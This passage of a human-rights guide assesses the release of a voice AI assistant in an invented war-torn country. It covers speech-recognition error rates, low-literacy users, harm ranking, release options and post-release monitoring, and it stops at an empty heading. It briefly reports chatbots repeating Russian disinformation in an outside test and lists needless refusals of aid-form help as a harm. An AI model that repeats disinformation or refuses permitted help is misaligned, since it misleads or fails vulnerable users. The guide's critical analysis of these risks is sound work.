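The developer's raters could approve all 600 replies in the northern language and still not know how well the assistant will serve northerners who cannot read. These users will speak their questions and listen to the answers, so speech software can add mistakes that the raters never saw. They also cannot read most of the safeguards around the answers, which are in writing.

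### Three different difficulties

"Low digital literacy" can mean that a person cannot read, is new to the internet, or does not know how an AI system works. Many people have all three difficulties, but each can occur alone. A trader who never learned to read may have sent voice notes for years. A nurse with her first smartphone can read a consent screen but may not realise that a company abroad will keep what she types. A civil servant who is online all day may believe that the assistant looks up every answer in an official database.

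GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to people in extreme poverty, offered recipients in rural Rwanda a ChatGPT-powered chatbot on WhatsApp. GiveDirectly's *The robots work at night* (2026) quotes one recipient who asked it, "Who are you that you answer me?" and another who asked, "What advice have the leaders given us?" The second person may have thought the chatbot spoke for the authorities. A notice that AI can make mistakes would not have corrected that belief.

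Each difficulty defeats the usual safeguards in its own way:

| Safeguard | Cannot read | New to the internet | Does not know how AI works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written warning | Cannot read it | May take it for an advertisement | May expect small slips, not a confident invention |
| Source link | Cannot check the page | May not know that the text opens a page, or may fear the data cost | May take the link itself as proof |
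| Consent screen | Presses whatever makes it disappear | May not know what storing data means | May think nobody can see a chat with a machine |
| Report button | Cannot find it or describe the problem | May not know who receives the report, or may fear trouble | May never suspect the answer |

Source links are a weak safeguard even for people who read well. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants in an online experiment clicked on sources 25.8 percent of the time. The rate was 63.8 percent in a separate study where people thought aloud, which can change how they behave. *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025), a survey and interview study of university students, found that frequent users trusted ChatGPT more, as did those who knew less about how language models work.

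Neither study tested people with low literacy, and experiments that do are hard to find. The developer should not guess whether a farmer who cannot read will trust a fluent voice more than a student would, or be warier because strangers have cheated her before.

The assistant can include the most important warning in its spoken answer, such as "I don't know whether anyone has checked this road today." Explaining the technology is harder. When GiveDirectly used phone records and AI to choose who would receive emergency cash, recipients found its first explanation hard to understand.

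### From a spoken question to a spoken answer

Suppose a mother in the north asks the assistant how to treat her child's diarrhoea. A typical voice system works in stages:

1. Her phone records the question, along with any motorbikes and other children nearby.
2. Speech recognition turns the sound into text.
3. If the model is weak in her language, other software translates the text into English.
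4. The model writes an answer.
5. The software translates the answer back.
6. A synthetic voice reads it aloud.
7. She has to remember it, because she cannot reread it.

Each stage works from the output of the one before, so mistakes carry forward. If she says that the child is not drinking and the recognition software misses the "not", the model may give a sensible answer about a child who is drinking. Some models process sound directly and skip some of these stages, but they can still get words wrong, and the developer may then have no transcript to check.

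The error rates below are invented. Each is the share of exchanges that lose or change an important part of their meaning at that stage, out of those that were still correct when they reached it.

| Stage | Error rate | Still correct, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | 15% | 850 |
| Translation into English | 5% | 808 |
| Model's answer | 5% | 767 |
| Translation back | 5% | 729 |
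| Synthetic voice | 3% | 707 |
| User's memory | 10% | 636 |

No stage fails more than 15 percent of the time, yet 36 percent of the exchanges leave the user with something wrong. The developer cannot reliably calculate this total by testing each stage alone and multiplying, because it depends on how often the same questions fail at several stages. The total could range from 15 percent, if the same difficult questions failed at every stage, to 43 percent, if no question failed twice. The developer therefore has to test the whole chain, from a recorded question to what the user remembers.

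The cheapest fix may be to have the assistant repeat the question before answering it. If users noticed 100 of the 150 misheard questions and asked again, and the software recognized 85 of those correctly, about 700 exchanges would end well instead of 636.

### How often the software mishears

Researchers usually report a word error rate, which is the number of words the software gets wrong, omits or adds, divided by the number the speaker said. It can exceed 100 percent if the software adds enough words.

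*WaxalNet* (Olufemi, Babatunde and colleagues, 2026) tested models on speech from people describing pictures in their own words in 19 African languages. *AfriVox-v2* (Awobade, Ashungafac and Olatunji, 2026) used conversations and unscripted recordings. *What Is in a WER?* (Hamed, 2026) tested them on Sudanese Arabic, some of it from broadcasts. For each study, the table compares the best general model with the best model that had extra training for the language or region.

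| Language | General model | With extra training | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 7.6% | 7.1% | Awobade and colleagues |
| Hausa | 26.9% | 28.5% | Awobade and colleagues |
| Oromo | 31.9% | 20.7% | Olufemi and colleagues |
| Amharic | 34.1% | 25.0% | Olufemi and colleagues |
| Fula | 52.7% | 37.4% | Olufemi and colleagues |
| Sudanese Arabic | 59.3% | 56.5% | Hamed |
| Tigrinya | 61.3% | 37.0% | Olufemi and colleagues |

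Speech recognition works no better in other languages of countries at war. In *Where Are We At with Automatic Speech Recognition for the Bambara Language?* (2026), the best system for Bambara, which is widely spoken in Mali, had an error rate of 47.5 percent. OpenAI's Whisper large-v3 had an error rate of 121 percent. *Benchmarking Multilingual Speech Models on Pashto* (2026) reports an error rate of 39.7 percent for the best model without special training, tested on recordings of people reading aloud. No version of Whisper transcribed more than 0.8 percent of the Pashto recordings in Pashto script.

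A list of supported languages shows little about how well a model handles each one. *Omnilingual ASR* (2025) presents a family of speech recognition models for more than 1,600 languages. The training data included Wolaytta, a language of southern Ethiopia, but the largest model still got 85.2 percent of words wrong in tests by Olufemi and colleagues. A smaller version with extra Wolaytta training got 36.6 percent wrong.

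Word error rates can overstate how much meaning is lost. Sudanese Arabic has no standard spelling, so a correct word can count as an error because the transcriber spelled it differently. When Hamed standardised the spelling, Whisper's error rate fell from 66.4 to 59.3 percent. *Linguistically Informed Evaluation of Multilingual ASR for African Languages* (Chen, Adeleke and Downey, 2026) reports a word error rate of 78.8 percent for Yoruba, but an error rate of 15.1 percent for the features that make up each sound. A language model may be able to guess the intended word from a nearly correct transcription, but tone was among the hardest features to recognise, and in Yoruba a different tone can make a different word.

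The published rates can also be too optimistic. The same Omnilingual model made more than twice as many errors on spontaneous Amharic (34.1 percent) as on Amharic read aloud (15.9 percent). A developer that records literate volunteers reading prepared questions will therefore test the wrong kind of speech. Error rates also vary by speaker, and for one of Hamed's adapted models they ranged from 35 to 60 percent across just five people. All of that model's training data came from two television programmes in the Khartoum dialect.

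Accents reduce accuracy even in well-supported languages. According to Awobade and colleagues, leading systems often have error rates below 5 percent on standard English tests, but their error rates are five to ten times higher with African accents.

Invented speech and wrong numbers need separate counts. On one Sudanese test, about 1.4 percent of Whisper's outputs were endless repetitions or stock phrases such as "subscribe to the channel", which an assistant might then try to answer. Wrong numbers matter because a misheard age or dose can kill. Awobade and colleagues report a "numeric error rate", but it counts every mistake in sentences that contain a number, so it does not show how often the number itself was wrong.

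### Signpost AI and its human reviewers

The International Rescue Committee (IRC) has run Signpost since 2015 to give displaced people local information about services, documents and their rights. Staff also answered individual questions. The IRC says research showed that this personal help made Signpost effective but was hard to expand, so it began testing AI.

Signpost AI uses retrieval-augmented generation. The software searches staff-approved sources and gives the relevant passages to a language model, which writes an answer from them. This makes made-up information less likely, but it cannot correct an outdated page or a misheard question. In the early pilots, answers met the IRC's quality standards about 75 percent of the time and staff productivity rose by nearly 70 percent. Staff had to review each answer before it was safe to send.

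At that rate, reviewers would have to catch about 250 substandard answers in every 1,000. If they caught nine out of ten, 25 would still reach users. Reviewers may also become less careful as they get used to approving drafts. *Harnessing AI for Humanitarian Impact* (Mandefro, 2026) warns that people tend to accept what a machine produces. It reviewed 11 aid projects, including Signpost AI. All 11 kept people in the process, but the aid sector had not settled who is accountable when a decision based on AI does harm.

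Signpost AI set out four criteria for chatbot answers in an undated document. An answer should be sensitive to trauma, clear and specific to the user, safe, and honest about what the chatbot can do. The team considered a separate criterion for accuracy and relevance but decided that the four partly covered it. For users who cannot check an answer, accuracy needs its own score, because a kind, clear and modest reply can still send a family to a clinic that closed last month.

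The fourth criterion came from the project's protection officers, who objected that the chatbot gave orders in an authoritative tone. Their objection is even stronger for speech, since a confident voice can sound like an official's. The criterion suits questions about where to seek help or whether to leave home, but not first aid, where someone whose brother is bleeding needs to hear "press hard on the wound."

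Mandefro gives Signpost AI 1.9 million users. In its profile *International Rescue Committee (IRC)*, data.org, which helped fund the project, counts 9,202 people served. The larger figure may include people who used the wider Signpost service, which has reached more than 20 million. The profile lists pilots in six countries, including Libya, and new languages including Dari, Pashto and Hausa.

None of these figures measures whether people understood the answers or benefited from them. The IRC has since described AI that helps moderators "across text and voice channels", but the 75 percent figure does not separate speech from text. A reviewer who sees only a written draft cannot tell whether the software misheard the question or whether the synthetic voice will mispronounce a medicine's name. For voice users, reviewers should be able to play both the original question and the spoken reply.

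### What other field projects measured

The IRC also runs aprendIA, a chatbot for teachers in north-east Nigeria, where an insurgency has lasted more than 15 years. It has grown from about 400 users to 4,700, and it works in local languages and over slow connections. This shows that an assistant can reach people in a conflict area through phones they already own. But the users are teachers, who can read, and the figures measure reach rather than learning.

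GiveDirectly's chatbot pilot in Rwanda is closer to the case of the northern villager, although Rwanda was not fighting a war at home. Between November 2025 and April 2026, 832 people had 21,169 interactions with the chatbot, including voice notes, photos and menu taps. They asked about livestock, marital conflict and a child's cough at night. The charity found that many less literate people used the chatbot mainly through voice notes, but that voice features were often slow or unreliable. The model also had far more information about the capital than about the villages.

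Many participants in a chatbot pilot by the charity GiveDirectly had no smartphone beforehand, according to *What 21,000 WhatsApp messages reveal about AI utility in extreme poverty contexts* (GiveDirectly, 2026). The post gives the number of people offered the chatbot (832) but not the number who used it, so the rate of uptake is unclear. The pilot did not measure whether the advice was correct or whether it helped. GiveDirectly plans to compare people who receive cash with people who receive cash and the chatbot, and says it will not expand the service unless it measurably improves lives.

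The pilot also shows why consent is difficult. Participants valued the chatbot partly because it felt private and did not judge them, but GiveDirectly's staff could review the conversations. GiveDirectly explained this when people enrolled and told them that using the chatbot would not affect their payments. One reader of its post doubted that people with little education who were receiving cash could truly consent. The doubt is reasonable, but without review the call centre could not have noticed and contacted someone in danger. To check what people understood, the developer should ask them a week after they enrol who can hear what they say.

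### Whose phone is it?

Safeguards usually assume that each account belongs to one person. In Myanmar, many shopkeepers set up Facebook accounts for their customers. A shopkeeper in the invented country who did the same on the messaging app could read customers' conversations with the assistant from another device, and may also have pressed "agree" for them.

In many poor countries women are less likely than men to own a phone, so a wife may have to borrow her husband's. If she sends a voice note asking about contraception or how to leave him, he may find it later. An assistant that remembers earlier conversations could do more damage by mentioning her question the next time he uses it. A developer that counts users by account would also miss her.

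Spoken answers can endanger users even on a private phone, because a neighbour can overhear them through a thin wall or a soldier can overhear them at a checkpoint. The risk increases if the assistant repeats the question to catch recognition errors, since it then says aloud what the user may have whispered. A written reply would avoid this problem but would not help someone who cannot read it.

The assistant could ask "Can you listen alone?" before answering a sensitive question and play the reply through the earpiece rather than the loudspeaker. It should turn memory off by default in places where people share phones and let users delete a question and its answer with one spoken command. The developer would have to check that the command also removes the recordings from the messaging app.

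### Testing what users understand

The developer can test for these problems with people who resemble its future users. It should recruit women and men, readers and non-readers, and people new to smartphones. Participants should use cheap phones in ordinary places, with the background noise and slow connections they have at home.

- **Repeat the advice.** The participant asks how to make a rehydration drink for a child, listens once and explains it to the tester in her own words. She passes only if she gets every essential part right: half a level teaspoon of salt and six of sugar in a litre of clean water.
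- **Notice a planted error.** In some of the answers, the assistant swaps the amounts of salt and sugar, which would make a dangerous drink. The tester records whether the participant objects, then corrects the error at once and makes sure she has understood.
- **Find a human.** The participant has a problem that the assistant cannot solve, such as a missing food payment. The tester measures whether she reaches a person who can act on it, how long it takes and whether she can do it on a borrowed phone with no credit.

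The first test should show whether the assistant misheard the question or the participant forgot the answer. If the participant gives the wrong amounts, the tester can replay the answer to check whether the assistant said them correctly. A shorter answer or a spoken reminder the next day may help the participant remember, but neither will correct errors in the speech recognition software.

The second test also needs correct answers for comparison, because someone who doubts everything would otherwise pass. Suppose 40 of 100 people object to the wrong recipe and 15 object to the correct one. The difference of 25 percentage points measures their ability to recognise the error better than the 40 percent alone. If the difference is small, the developer cannot rely on users to catch or report mistakes.

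Small samples give imprecise estimates. If 80 of 100 people repeat the advice correctly, the true rate could plausibly be between 71 and 87 percent. The developer should report results for readers and non-readers separately, as with the northern and southern raters.

Reaching a human helps a user only if that person has the authority to fix the problem. An opinion piece, The National's *Should we trust AI with humanitarian aid?* (2026), describes Razia, a woman in a Rohingya camp in Bangladesh who had wrongly lost her place on a food register. A chatbot passed her case to someone who could decide it, and she was back on the register within a day. Azmat, an elderly man who could not update his biometric record, lost his aid and had nobody to appeal to.

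## Ranking the harms and deciding whether to release

The developer in this example has a long list of findings and three weeks until launch. Its assessors cannot fix everything in time, so they must decide which harms to address first and whether to release the assistant at all. The country, ratings and results are invented.

### Two harms, two possible orders

The assessors rate each harm from 1 to 5 on the three parts of severity: scale, scope and irremediability (how hard the harm is to remedy). For scope, 1 means fewer than ten people, and each extra point means about ten times as many. They also rate likelihood, from 1 (hardly ever) to 5 (every day).

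An assistant that tells a bus driver a mined road is clear causes a rare but lethal harm. Giving last week's grain price as today's is a common error, and the harm is minor because farmers sell for only slightly too little.

| | Scale | Scope | Irremediability | Severity | Likelihood | Severity × likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mined road called clear | 5 | 2 | 5 | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Old grain price | 2 | 5 | 2 | 20 | 5 | 100 |

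If a team multiplies the three parts of severity, the road error ranks first, with a score of 50 to the grain price's 20. If it also multiplies by likelihood, as companies typically do in their risk registers, the grain price ranks first, by 100 to 50. The team could then spend its three weeks on grain prices and launch with the road error unfixed.

Under the Guiding Principles, the road comes first. OHCHR explains that a low probability cannot by itself justify giving a severe harm lower priority. *Human Rights Impact Assessment Guidance and Toolbox* (Götzmann, Bansal and colleagues, 2020), a guide for the Danish Institute for Human Rights, leaves likelihood out of severity. It uses likelihood at the start to decide which issues to study, and at the end to decide which countermeasures to carry out first. If two errors are equally severe, the company can start with the more common one.

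One reason for this rule is that delay can make some harms impossible to remedy. The company can repay the farmers next month, but no payment can bring back a dead passenger, and OHCHR considers compensation relevant only to the extent that it returns people to their earlier situation.

Likelihood is also the rating the company knows least about before launch. Running 300 tests without a failure cannot rule out a failure rate of 1 percent. The rating also depends on whether assessors count errors per conversation or per year. An engineer might give a one-in-a-million error the lowest rating, but at 50,000 conversations a day it would happen about 18 times a year.

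The objection that probability has to count if we want to prevent as much harm as possible would be a good argument if the ratings were real quantities, but they are only points on a five-point scale. Suppose the road error kills two people a year on average, while the price error costs 20,000 farmers one dollar each. Few people would consider the lost money twice as bad as the deaths, yet that is what scores of 100 and 50 imply. The price error ranks higher because the scale rates a death as 5 and a small loss as 2, which greatly understates the difference between them.

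Putting severity first could also lead the company to spend all its time on far-fetched disasters, but the assessors can exclude these when they choose what to study. The ranking matters only when the company cannot deal with everything at once. An engineer could add a date to every grain price in an afternoon, and there is no reason to delay that until the problem of the roads is solved.

### What a score can hide

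The road's severity score of 50 comes from a few people's judgements rather than measurement. If the assessors lowered its scope from 2 to 1, the score would fall to 25. If they raised the scale of the grain price error from 2 to 3, that error's score would rise to 30. Either change alone would leave the road first, but both together would put the grain price error ahead.

Multiplying the ratings can also rank a harm too low if it is extreme in one way and small in another. If the assistant falsely names a villager as an informer, the assessors might rate the harm 5 for scale, 1 for scope and 5 for irremediability, which gives 25. Needless refusals to help people with aid forms might rate 3 on each, which gives 27. The refusals would then rank above an accusation that could get someone killed, although under the Principles a harm can be severe on one characteristic alone. The assessors therefore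 need a rule that puts any harm that could kill someone in the top group, whatever its score.

The same rule should cover gross abuses such as summary executions and torture, which OHCHR says always deserve priority. If the army could use chat records to find and kill people, the assessors should not rank that danger lower because it scores low on likelihood or scope.

#### Who chooses the numbers

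A product manager whose bonus depends on the launch date has a reason to give harms low scores, and an assessor from the capital may misjudge what a loss means in a village. Götzmann and colleagues say assessors must work out severity with the people affected, because the same loss can hurt some of them much more than others. For example, the death of one animal is worse for a family that lives off it than for a farmer with 100 animals.

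The grain price error could be more serious for the same reason. A household that sells its only surplus sack to pay for medicine might rate the error 4 for scale, and small losses can add up if they happen every market day. As in the language tests, northerners and southerners should give separate ratings, and the assessors should show both sets to whoever makes the decision.

#### Groups too small to register

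Suppose 900 herders in the north speak a third language. Even a harm that affected all of them would rate only 3 for scope, while a minor fault in the capital could rate 5.

Assessing harms one at a time can also hide discrimination. Götzmann and colleagues give the example of ten harms that each affect five people in 100. Each looks small, but the same five people may suffer all ten. To guard against this, the assessors can record who each harm affects, as well as how many, and rate scope by the share of each group affected. If the herders appear in most rows, their situation needs its own review.

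Scoring is still useful despite these faults, because it forces assessors to compare harms they might otherwise discuss separately and shows where they disagree. But a company should be able to defend its priorities in words. Governments have given companies little help with this. Global NAPs' *Guiding Principle 24*, an archived comparison of 19 countries' national plans on business and human rights, lists specific guidance on priorities from only one, Norway. The Norwegian plan's main principle is that a company should explain its reasons.

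### The release options

A company has more choices than launching or cancelling. The table runs from the least restrictive to the most.

| Option | What it prevents | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Full release | Only what the ordinary safeguards catch | Everyone meets the untested failures at once |
| Release with limits on topics, features or languages | Harms that depend on a particular answer or feature | Some harmless requests fail, and users may not know why |
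| Staged trial with local partners | A hidden failure reaching the whole country | Participants bear the risk, partners need staff and pay, and most people wait |
| Access through vetted organisations | Unsupervised answers and much deliberate misuse | People whom these organisations don't reach get nothing, and staff see private questions |
| Delay | A launch before repairs or during a dangerous period | People lose the benefits for as long as it lasts |
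| No release | Harm through the company's own service | People lose all the benefits, and the company loses its influence over what they use instead |

Limits on features are usually the most reliable. An assistant with no access to a user's contacts cannot message those contacts. Asking the user to confirm an action is a weaker limit. According to 9to5Google (2026), Google's Gemini assistant in the Chrome browser asks for confirmation before it sends an email or adds an event to a calendar. Confirmation can stop a mistake, but a soldier holding somebody's unlocked phone would confirm the action.

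Limits on topics are harder to get right. If the developer in the invented country blocked every question about mines, the assistant could not tell a child to stay away from an unexploded shell. A narrower limit would stop it from declaring a road clear of mines but let it tell people whom to ask.

Removing the northern language might protect nobody, even though it looks cautious. Northerners would have to use the army's language to ask about wounds. Some would type in their own language anyway, and the model might answer, since removing a language from the menu leaves the model unchanged.

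In a staged trial, people use the assistant themselves while partners help them and look for problems. When access is through vetted organisations, a nurse or legal adviser asks on their behalf and checks the answer. This check makes a question about a drug dose safer, but a woman who wants to leave her husband may not want to tell the local clinic.

If the company delays the launch by two months without deciding what must change, it will probably face the same problems with less time to solve them.

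### For and against withholding an assistant

The right to freedom of expression includes the right to seek and receive information. Where an army blocks news sites and the clinics have closed, an assistant may be one of the few sources of information left. Withholding it can also widen inequalities. OpenAI argues for broad access to AI so that it creates opportunity for "people everywhere, not just a few early adopters". OpenAI profits from wider use, but a student in the north is still at a disadvantage if students in the capital have a free tutor and she does not.

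Some people will use an assistant even if the company doesn't offer it to them. In April 2024 VPN Central's *Countries Where ChatGPT is Not Available* listed excluded countries and directed readers to ways around the block. Using these workarounds carries its own dangers, including arrest in Myanmar. OpenAI may also block or suspend an account used from an unsupported country, according to its *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories*, so a user could lose access just when she needs it.

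People with money and contacts can also evade location restrictions more easily. Anthropic's *I don't have a phone number from a supported location* explains that users of Claude must be physically in a supported location and have a phone number from one. A displaced farmer probably can't get around these requirements, though a businessman with a foreign SIM card and a VPN may.

A VPN can remove local protections too. If the developer turns off dangerous answers only for users in the north, a northerner whose VPN makes her appear to be in Paris will still receive them. Limits based on a question's subject or language would work better than limits based only on location. Other people will use apps built on open-weight models, where the company's safeguards do not apply.

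However, releasing an assistant early can amount to testing it on the people with the least protection. Medical researchers normally need an ethics committee's approval and each participant's consent, but an app's owner can add an assistant through an update without either. If the assistant fails in the north of the invented country, the victims have no working court to turn to, and some of them will never have used the assistant. The company may then correct the fault for all its customers, but only after it has harmed people in a war zone.

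Götzmann and colleagues argue that, under the Principles, a company cannot make up for harming some people by doing good elsewhere. On this reading, the number of people an early release will help, which its defenders often cite, does not offset the harm to others. But OHCHR also tells companies at risk of involvement in gross abuses to consider how leaving would affect people's rights.

These two principles are compatible if the company asks who takes the risk and who benefits. A man who asks how to treat his bleeding brother accepts the risk of a wrong answer on his brother's behalf, and he may have no other source of advice. If he knows that the answer could be wrong, there is a good case for letting him ask. The villager whom the assistant names as an informer gains nothing from the conversation, so its usefulness to other people cannot justify the danger to him.

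The decision also depends on whether people already have the service. OHCHR defines an adverse impact as an action that removes or reduces someone's ability to enjoy their rights. Delaying a launch takes away nothing people already had, but withdrawing an assistant they rely on may take something away. A company therefore has more freedom to be cautious before release than afterwards. It has less freedom if it serves one community and leaves out another, because unequal treatment can itself be a harm.

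A short delay or a limited release is easier to justify than permanent exclusion. Exclusion is easiest to justify when the main danger is to non-users and no limit on the product would remove it.

### Where the main assistants are available now

The leading developers' public lists of supported countries include most fragile states. In mid-2026 OpenAI offered ChatGPT in 36 of the 38 places on the World Bank's last combined list of fragile and conflict-affected situations, all except Syria and Venezuela. OpenAI's *Supported countries and territories*, which applies to businesses that build on its models, includes the same 36.

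Google's equivalent list for developers includes 35 of the 38, but not the same ones:

| Country | ChatGPT | Google's Gemini for developers |
|---|---|---|
| Afghanistan | Yes | No |
| Ethiopia | Yes | Yes |
| Myanmar | Yes | No |
| Sri Lanka (not on the World Bank's list) | Yes | Yes |
| Sudan | Yes | Yes |
| Syria | No | No |
| Ukraine | Yes, with exceptions | Yes |
| Venezuela | No | Yes |
| Yemen | Yes | Yes |

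The comparison is imperfect because Google's list does not cover the Gemini app for ordinary users. Google also suggests that developers in unlisted countries try its cloud platform, Vertex AI, so some of them may still be able to build on Gemini. Still, the two companies reached opposite results for Afghanistan, Myanmar and Venezuela, and neither list includes a reason.

OpenAI's list of supported countries now includes Afghanistan, Ethiopia, Somalia, Sudan and Yemen. These are recent additions if VPN Central was right in 2024, when it listed all five as excluded. VPN Central is a weak source because it promotes VPNs, but it worked from OpenAI's own list. OpenAI may have studied the five countries before opening ChatGPT there, but the list does not show whether it did. OpenAI also states in its developer guidance that it publishes no separate list of unsupported places, so outsiders have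 to work out the exclusions themselves.

The reasons companies give are mostly about law and security. According to an older Google help page, from when the Gemini app ran on Gemini 1.5 Flash, the app was available in over 230 countries and territories. Google promised to expand availability in line with local regulations and its AI principles. Those principles could cover danger to local people, but the page doesn't list any country excluded because of them.

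Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) cites "legal, regulatory, and security risks". RTÉ's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* names China, Russia, North Korea and Iran among the excluded countries. Anthropic's explanation mainly concerns governments that could force companies to share data or help their armed forces and intelligence services. That concern is about how people in those countries might use the model rather than how the model might harm them.

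Sanctions probably explain some exclusions, but it is unclear whether they explain Syria's. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Request to Review and Enable OpenAI Services Access for Users in Syria*, a user pointed out that the United States had announced the end of its comprehensive trade embargo in December 2025. In another thread, *OpenAI availability in Syria*, a user asked why OpenAI was still blocking Syrian developers. The replies suggested legal, compliance and operational reasons, but gave no official explanation. A company may need time to check its obligations after sanctions end, but it could at least tell people that it is doing so.

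A government order can also cut off access suddenly. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the US government directed Anthropic in June 2026 to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both for all customers but kept its other models available. It has since released newer versions of Fable, but a clinic that depended on one of the disabled models could have lost it for reasons unrelated to its patients.

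Meta came closer to a staged release. Meta (2024) announced in July 2024 that its assistant was available in 22 countries. The newest included Cameroon, which is on the World Bank's conflict list. PYMNTS's *Meta Expanding AI Chatbot to Brazil and UK* describes a later stage that included Yemen and support for Arabic. Neither account describes a result that would have made Meta stop between stages. Without one, adding countries gradually spreads out the work of a launch but does not test whether the launch is safe. Meta still describes its separate AI app and website as "not yet available everywhere", without giving a reason.

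Country lists also give little information about languages, and OpenAI's give none. According to Google's older help page, the Gemini app supported more than 40 languages, and 9to5Google reports that Gemini in Chrome supports Amharic. Amharic support helps many Ethiopians, but it does not show that the safeguards work in Amharic or that a Tigrinya speaker would get a usable answer.

### A decision for the invented country

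The assessors advise the developer to run a limited trial with local partners in both languages instead of launching in three weeks. If the results are good enough, a wider release would follow after the election, which is four months away. Preparation will take a month and the trial 12 weeks. About 2,000 people in the capital and 2,000 in the north will take part, recruited through clinics and associations of displaced people.

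The ranking determines how the assistant will treat each danger:

| Harm | Why it has this priority | What the developer does in the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Army obtains chat records | Could lead to torture or killings | Turns off memory and agent features, and deletes conversations after seven days |
| Villager named as an informer | Could kill a person who gains nothing from the assistant | Blocks guesses about whether a private person works for either side |
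| Mined road called clear | Could kill everyone on a bus | Never declares a road clear, and gives the mine-clearance team's number |
| Wrong first-aid advice | Could kill, but the user may have no other help | Answers from instructions that nurses have checked in both languages |
| Old grain price | Causes small losses that the company can repay | Shows the date of every price |

Keeping conversations for seven days is a compromise between giving raters time to check them for dangerous answers and limiting how many the army could demand. The partners will explain this to participants before they enrol, and check a week later that they understood.

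Testing alone could not show that the road answers were safe enough, because even 3,000 tests without a failure would not rule out 50 failures a day. The assessors therefore decided to block the dangerous answer instead of trying to prove that it was almost always right. They will still have to test the block, because users may phrase the question in ways that it misses.

They rejected a full release because northern raters had objected to answers about the fighting far more often than southern raters. Limiting access to vetted organisations would have been safer than a trial, but it would not have shown how people use the assistant on their own, and few such organisations still work in the north. Cancelling could have led the app's owner to install an open-weight model with weaker safeguards, over which the developer would have had no leverage.

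The most debatable part of the decision is making people in the capital wait about five months for an assistant that already works well in their language. Some will lose real benefits, and others will find another service. The assessors accepted the delay because launching only in the army's language could deepen the grievance behind the war, and because a mistake during the election campaign could spread before anyone corrected it. They could be wrong about how northerners would react, so they made that judgement one of those the trial can overturn.

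Before the trial starts, the developer writes down which evidence would change its decision:

| Evidence | New decision |
|---|---|
| Raters find no dangerous answers among 3,000 in each language, and partners hear of nobody punished for using the assistant | Release it in both languages after the election, with the same limits |
| Only the national-language answers pass, and northern groups say they would rather the capital went ahead | Release it in the national language after the election and continue the northern trial |
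| The assistant identifies a villager as an informer despite the block | Stop the trial until engineers have fixed the cause and raters have repeated the tests |
| Fighting closes more clinics, and aid groups ask for the first-aid answers sooner | Offer those answers early through the aid groups |
| The app's owner refuses to delete conversations or insists on agent features | Do not release it through this app |
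| A new law requires the company to keep chats where the army can read them | Do not release it while the law applies |

The head of the product team and a senior manager responsible for human rights must both agree that the evidence meets these conditions. The partners can pause the trial in their own area if they think people are in danger. The developer will publish the decision and the reasons for it, but leave out the partners' names and the trial's locations, since armed men could use them to find the participants.

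## Monitoring, crisis response and remedy after release

Suppose the trial in the invented country goes well, and the developer releases the assistant in both languages after the election. The developer keeps the limits from the trial, including the deletion of conversations after seven days. It has to notice harm in conversations before they are deleted, and some of them are in a language that few of its employees can read.

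### Learning about harm in private conversations

A company has five main ways to look for harm, and all of them work less well in the northern language:

| Method | What it can find | What it misses in the northern language |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregated usage analysis | Sudden changes in what many people ask | Subjects that few people raise, and local terms the software misreads |
| Classifiers | Messages that resemble known dangers | New slurs and code words |
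| User reports | Mistakes that users recognise | False answers that users believe, and complaints from people who cannot read the button |
| Trusted partners | Harm that people describe to an organisation they know | Harm in places that partners cannot reach or have fled |
| Outside researchers | Patterns in answers to test questions | Languages the researchers do not speak, and everything in real conversations |

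*Clio* (2024) describes a tool that Anthropic built to study how people use Claude without having employees read the conversations. A model summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. Software then groups similar summaries, and the model gives each group a title. Anthropic has applied the tool to a million conversations and uses it to watch for unforeseen problems during major world events.

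In the invented country, such a tool could show that questions about one village's well had tripled overnight. It might not show that the assistant had wrongly called the water safe, because a group's title describes what people discussed, not whether the answers were true. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data* also explains that the tool applies minimum group sizes to avoid revealing information about small groups. If the minimum were 50 people and only 30 northerners had asked about the well, the tool would not report their questions. A lower minimum would reveal more but make those 30 people easier to identify.

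A classifier can flag more conversations than human raters can check. If it flags 2 percent of 50,000 daily conversations, four raters who spend five minutes on each can check 384 of the 1,000 flags in an eight-hour day. During the fighting between Israel and Hamas in May 2021, Meta's caseload rose as much as tenfold on peak days, according to BSR. If the number of flags rose tenfold, the same four raters could check fewer than 4 percent of them. The developer should therefore decide in advance which flags the raters check first.

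Meta (2026) reports that its trusted partners' work led it to remove more than 60,000 pieces of content in 2025. Those partners mostly looked at posts, whereas a partner in the north will learn of an assistant's dangerous answer only if somebody mentions it. The developer could therefore pay clinics to ask people with badly treated wounds where they got their advice.

Outside researchers can test an assistant without seeing anyone's conversations. In an older test, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, gave ten chatbots 57 prompts each about Russian disinformation. About 32 percent of the replies repeated the disinformation, some with a disclaimer. The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre invited all ten companies to respond, but none did, according to its *Leading AI chatbots spread Russian disinformation narratives, new research shows*. Such prompts are usually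 harder than ordinary questions, but companies should still take outside findings seriously. Microsoft learned this when a newspaper reported on a military customer's use of its services.

### When the records are dangerous

Monitoring creates records that a state can demand, and a list of flagged accounts may be more dangerous than the conversations themselves. If a classifier labels messages "supports the insurgents", the army can obtain a ready-made list of suspects. The developer should instead use labels that describe the assistant's possible mistake, such as "unsafe medical answer", and delete them when it deletes the conversations.

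Meta has built a stronger protection for some of its assistant's features on WhatsApp, such as summarising messages. Its Private Processing system handles these requests in a sealed part of a server. Meta says that nobody, including its own staff, can read the messages there and that it does not store them afterwards. If so, Meta would have no messages from these features to give an army, but it also could not discover that a summary had turned "the road is not safe" into "the road is safe". It would have to rely on its own tests and user reports to find such errors.

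A company must also decide when to volunteer information. Insurance Business' *Most AI chatbots aid in planning violent attacks*, citing Euronews, reports that an OpenAI employee flagged a user's conversations before that user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, but that nobody passed the warning to the authorities. In the invented country, the police might torture a northerner over an angry message, so calling them could be dangerous, even though many people would want the company to do so in a case like Tumbler Ridge. The company could suspend the account or warn the intended victim through a partner, and require a senior human rights manager to approve any contact with the police.

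### A crisis procedure

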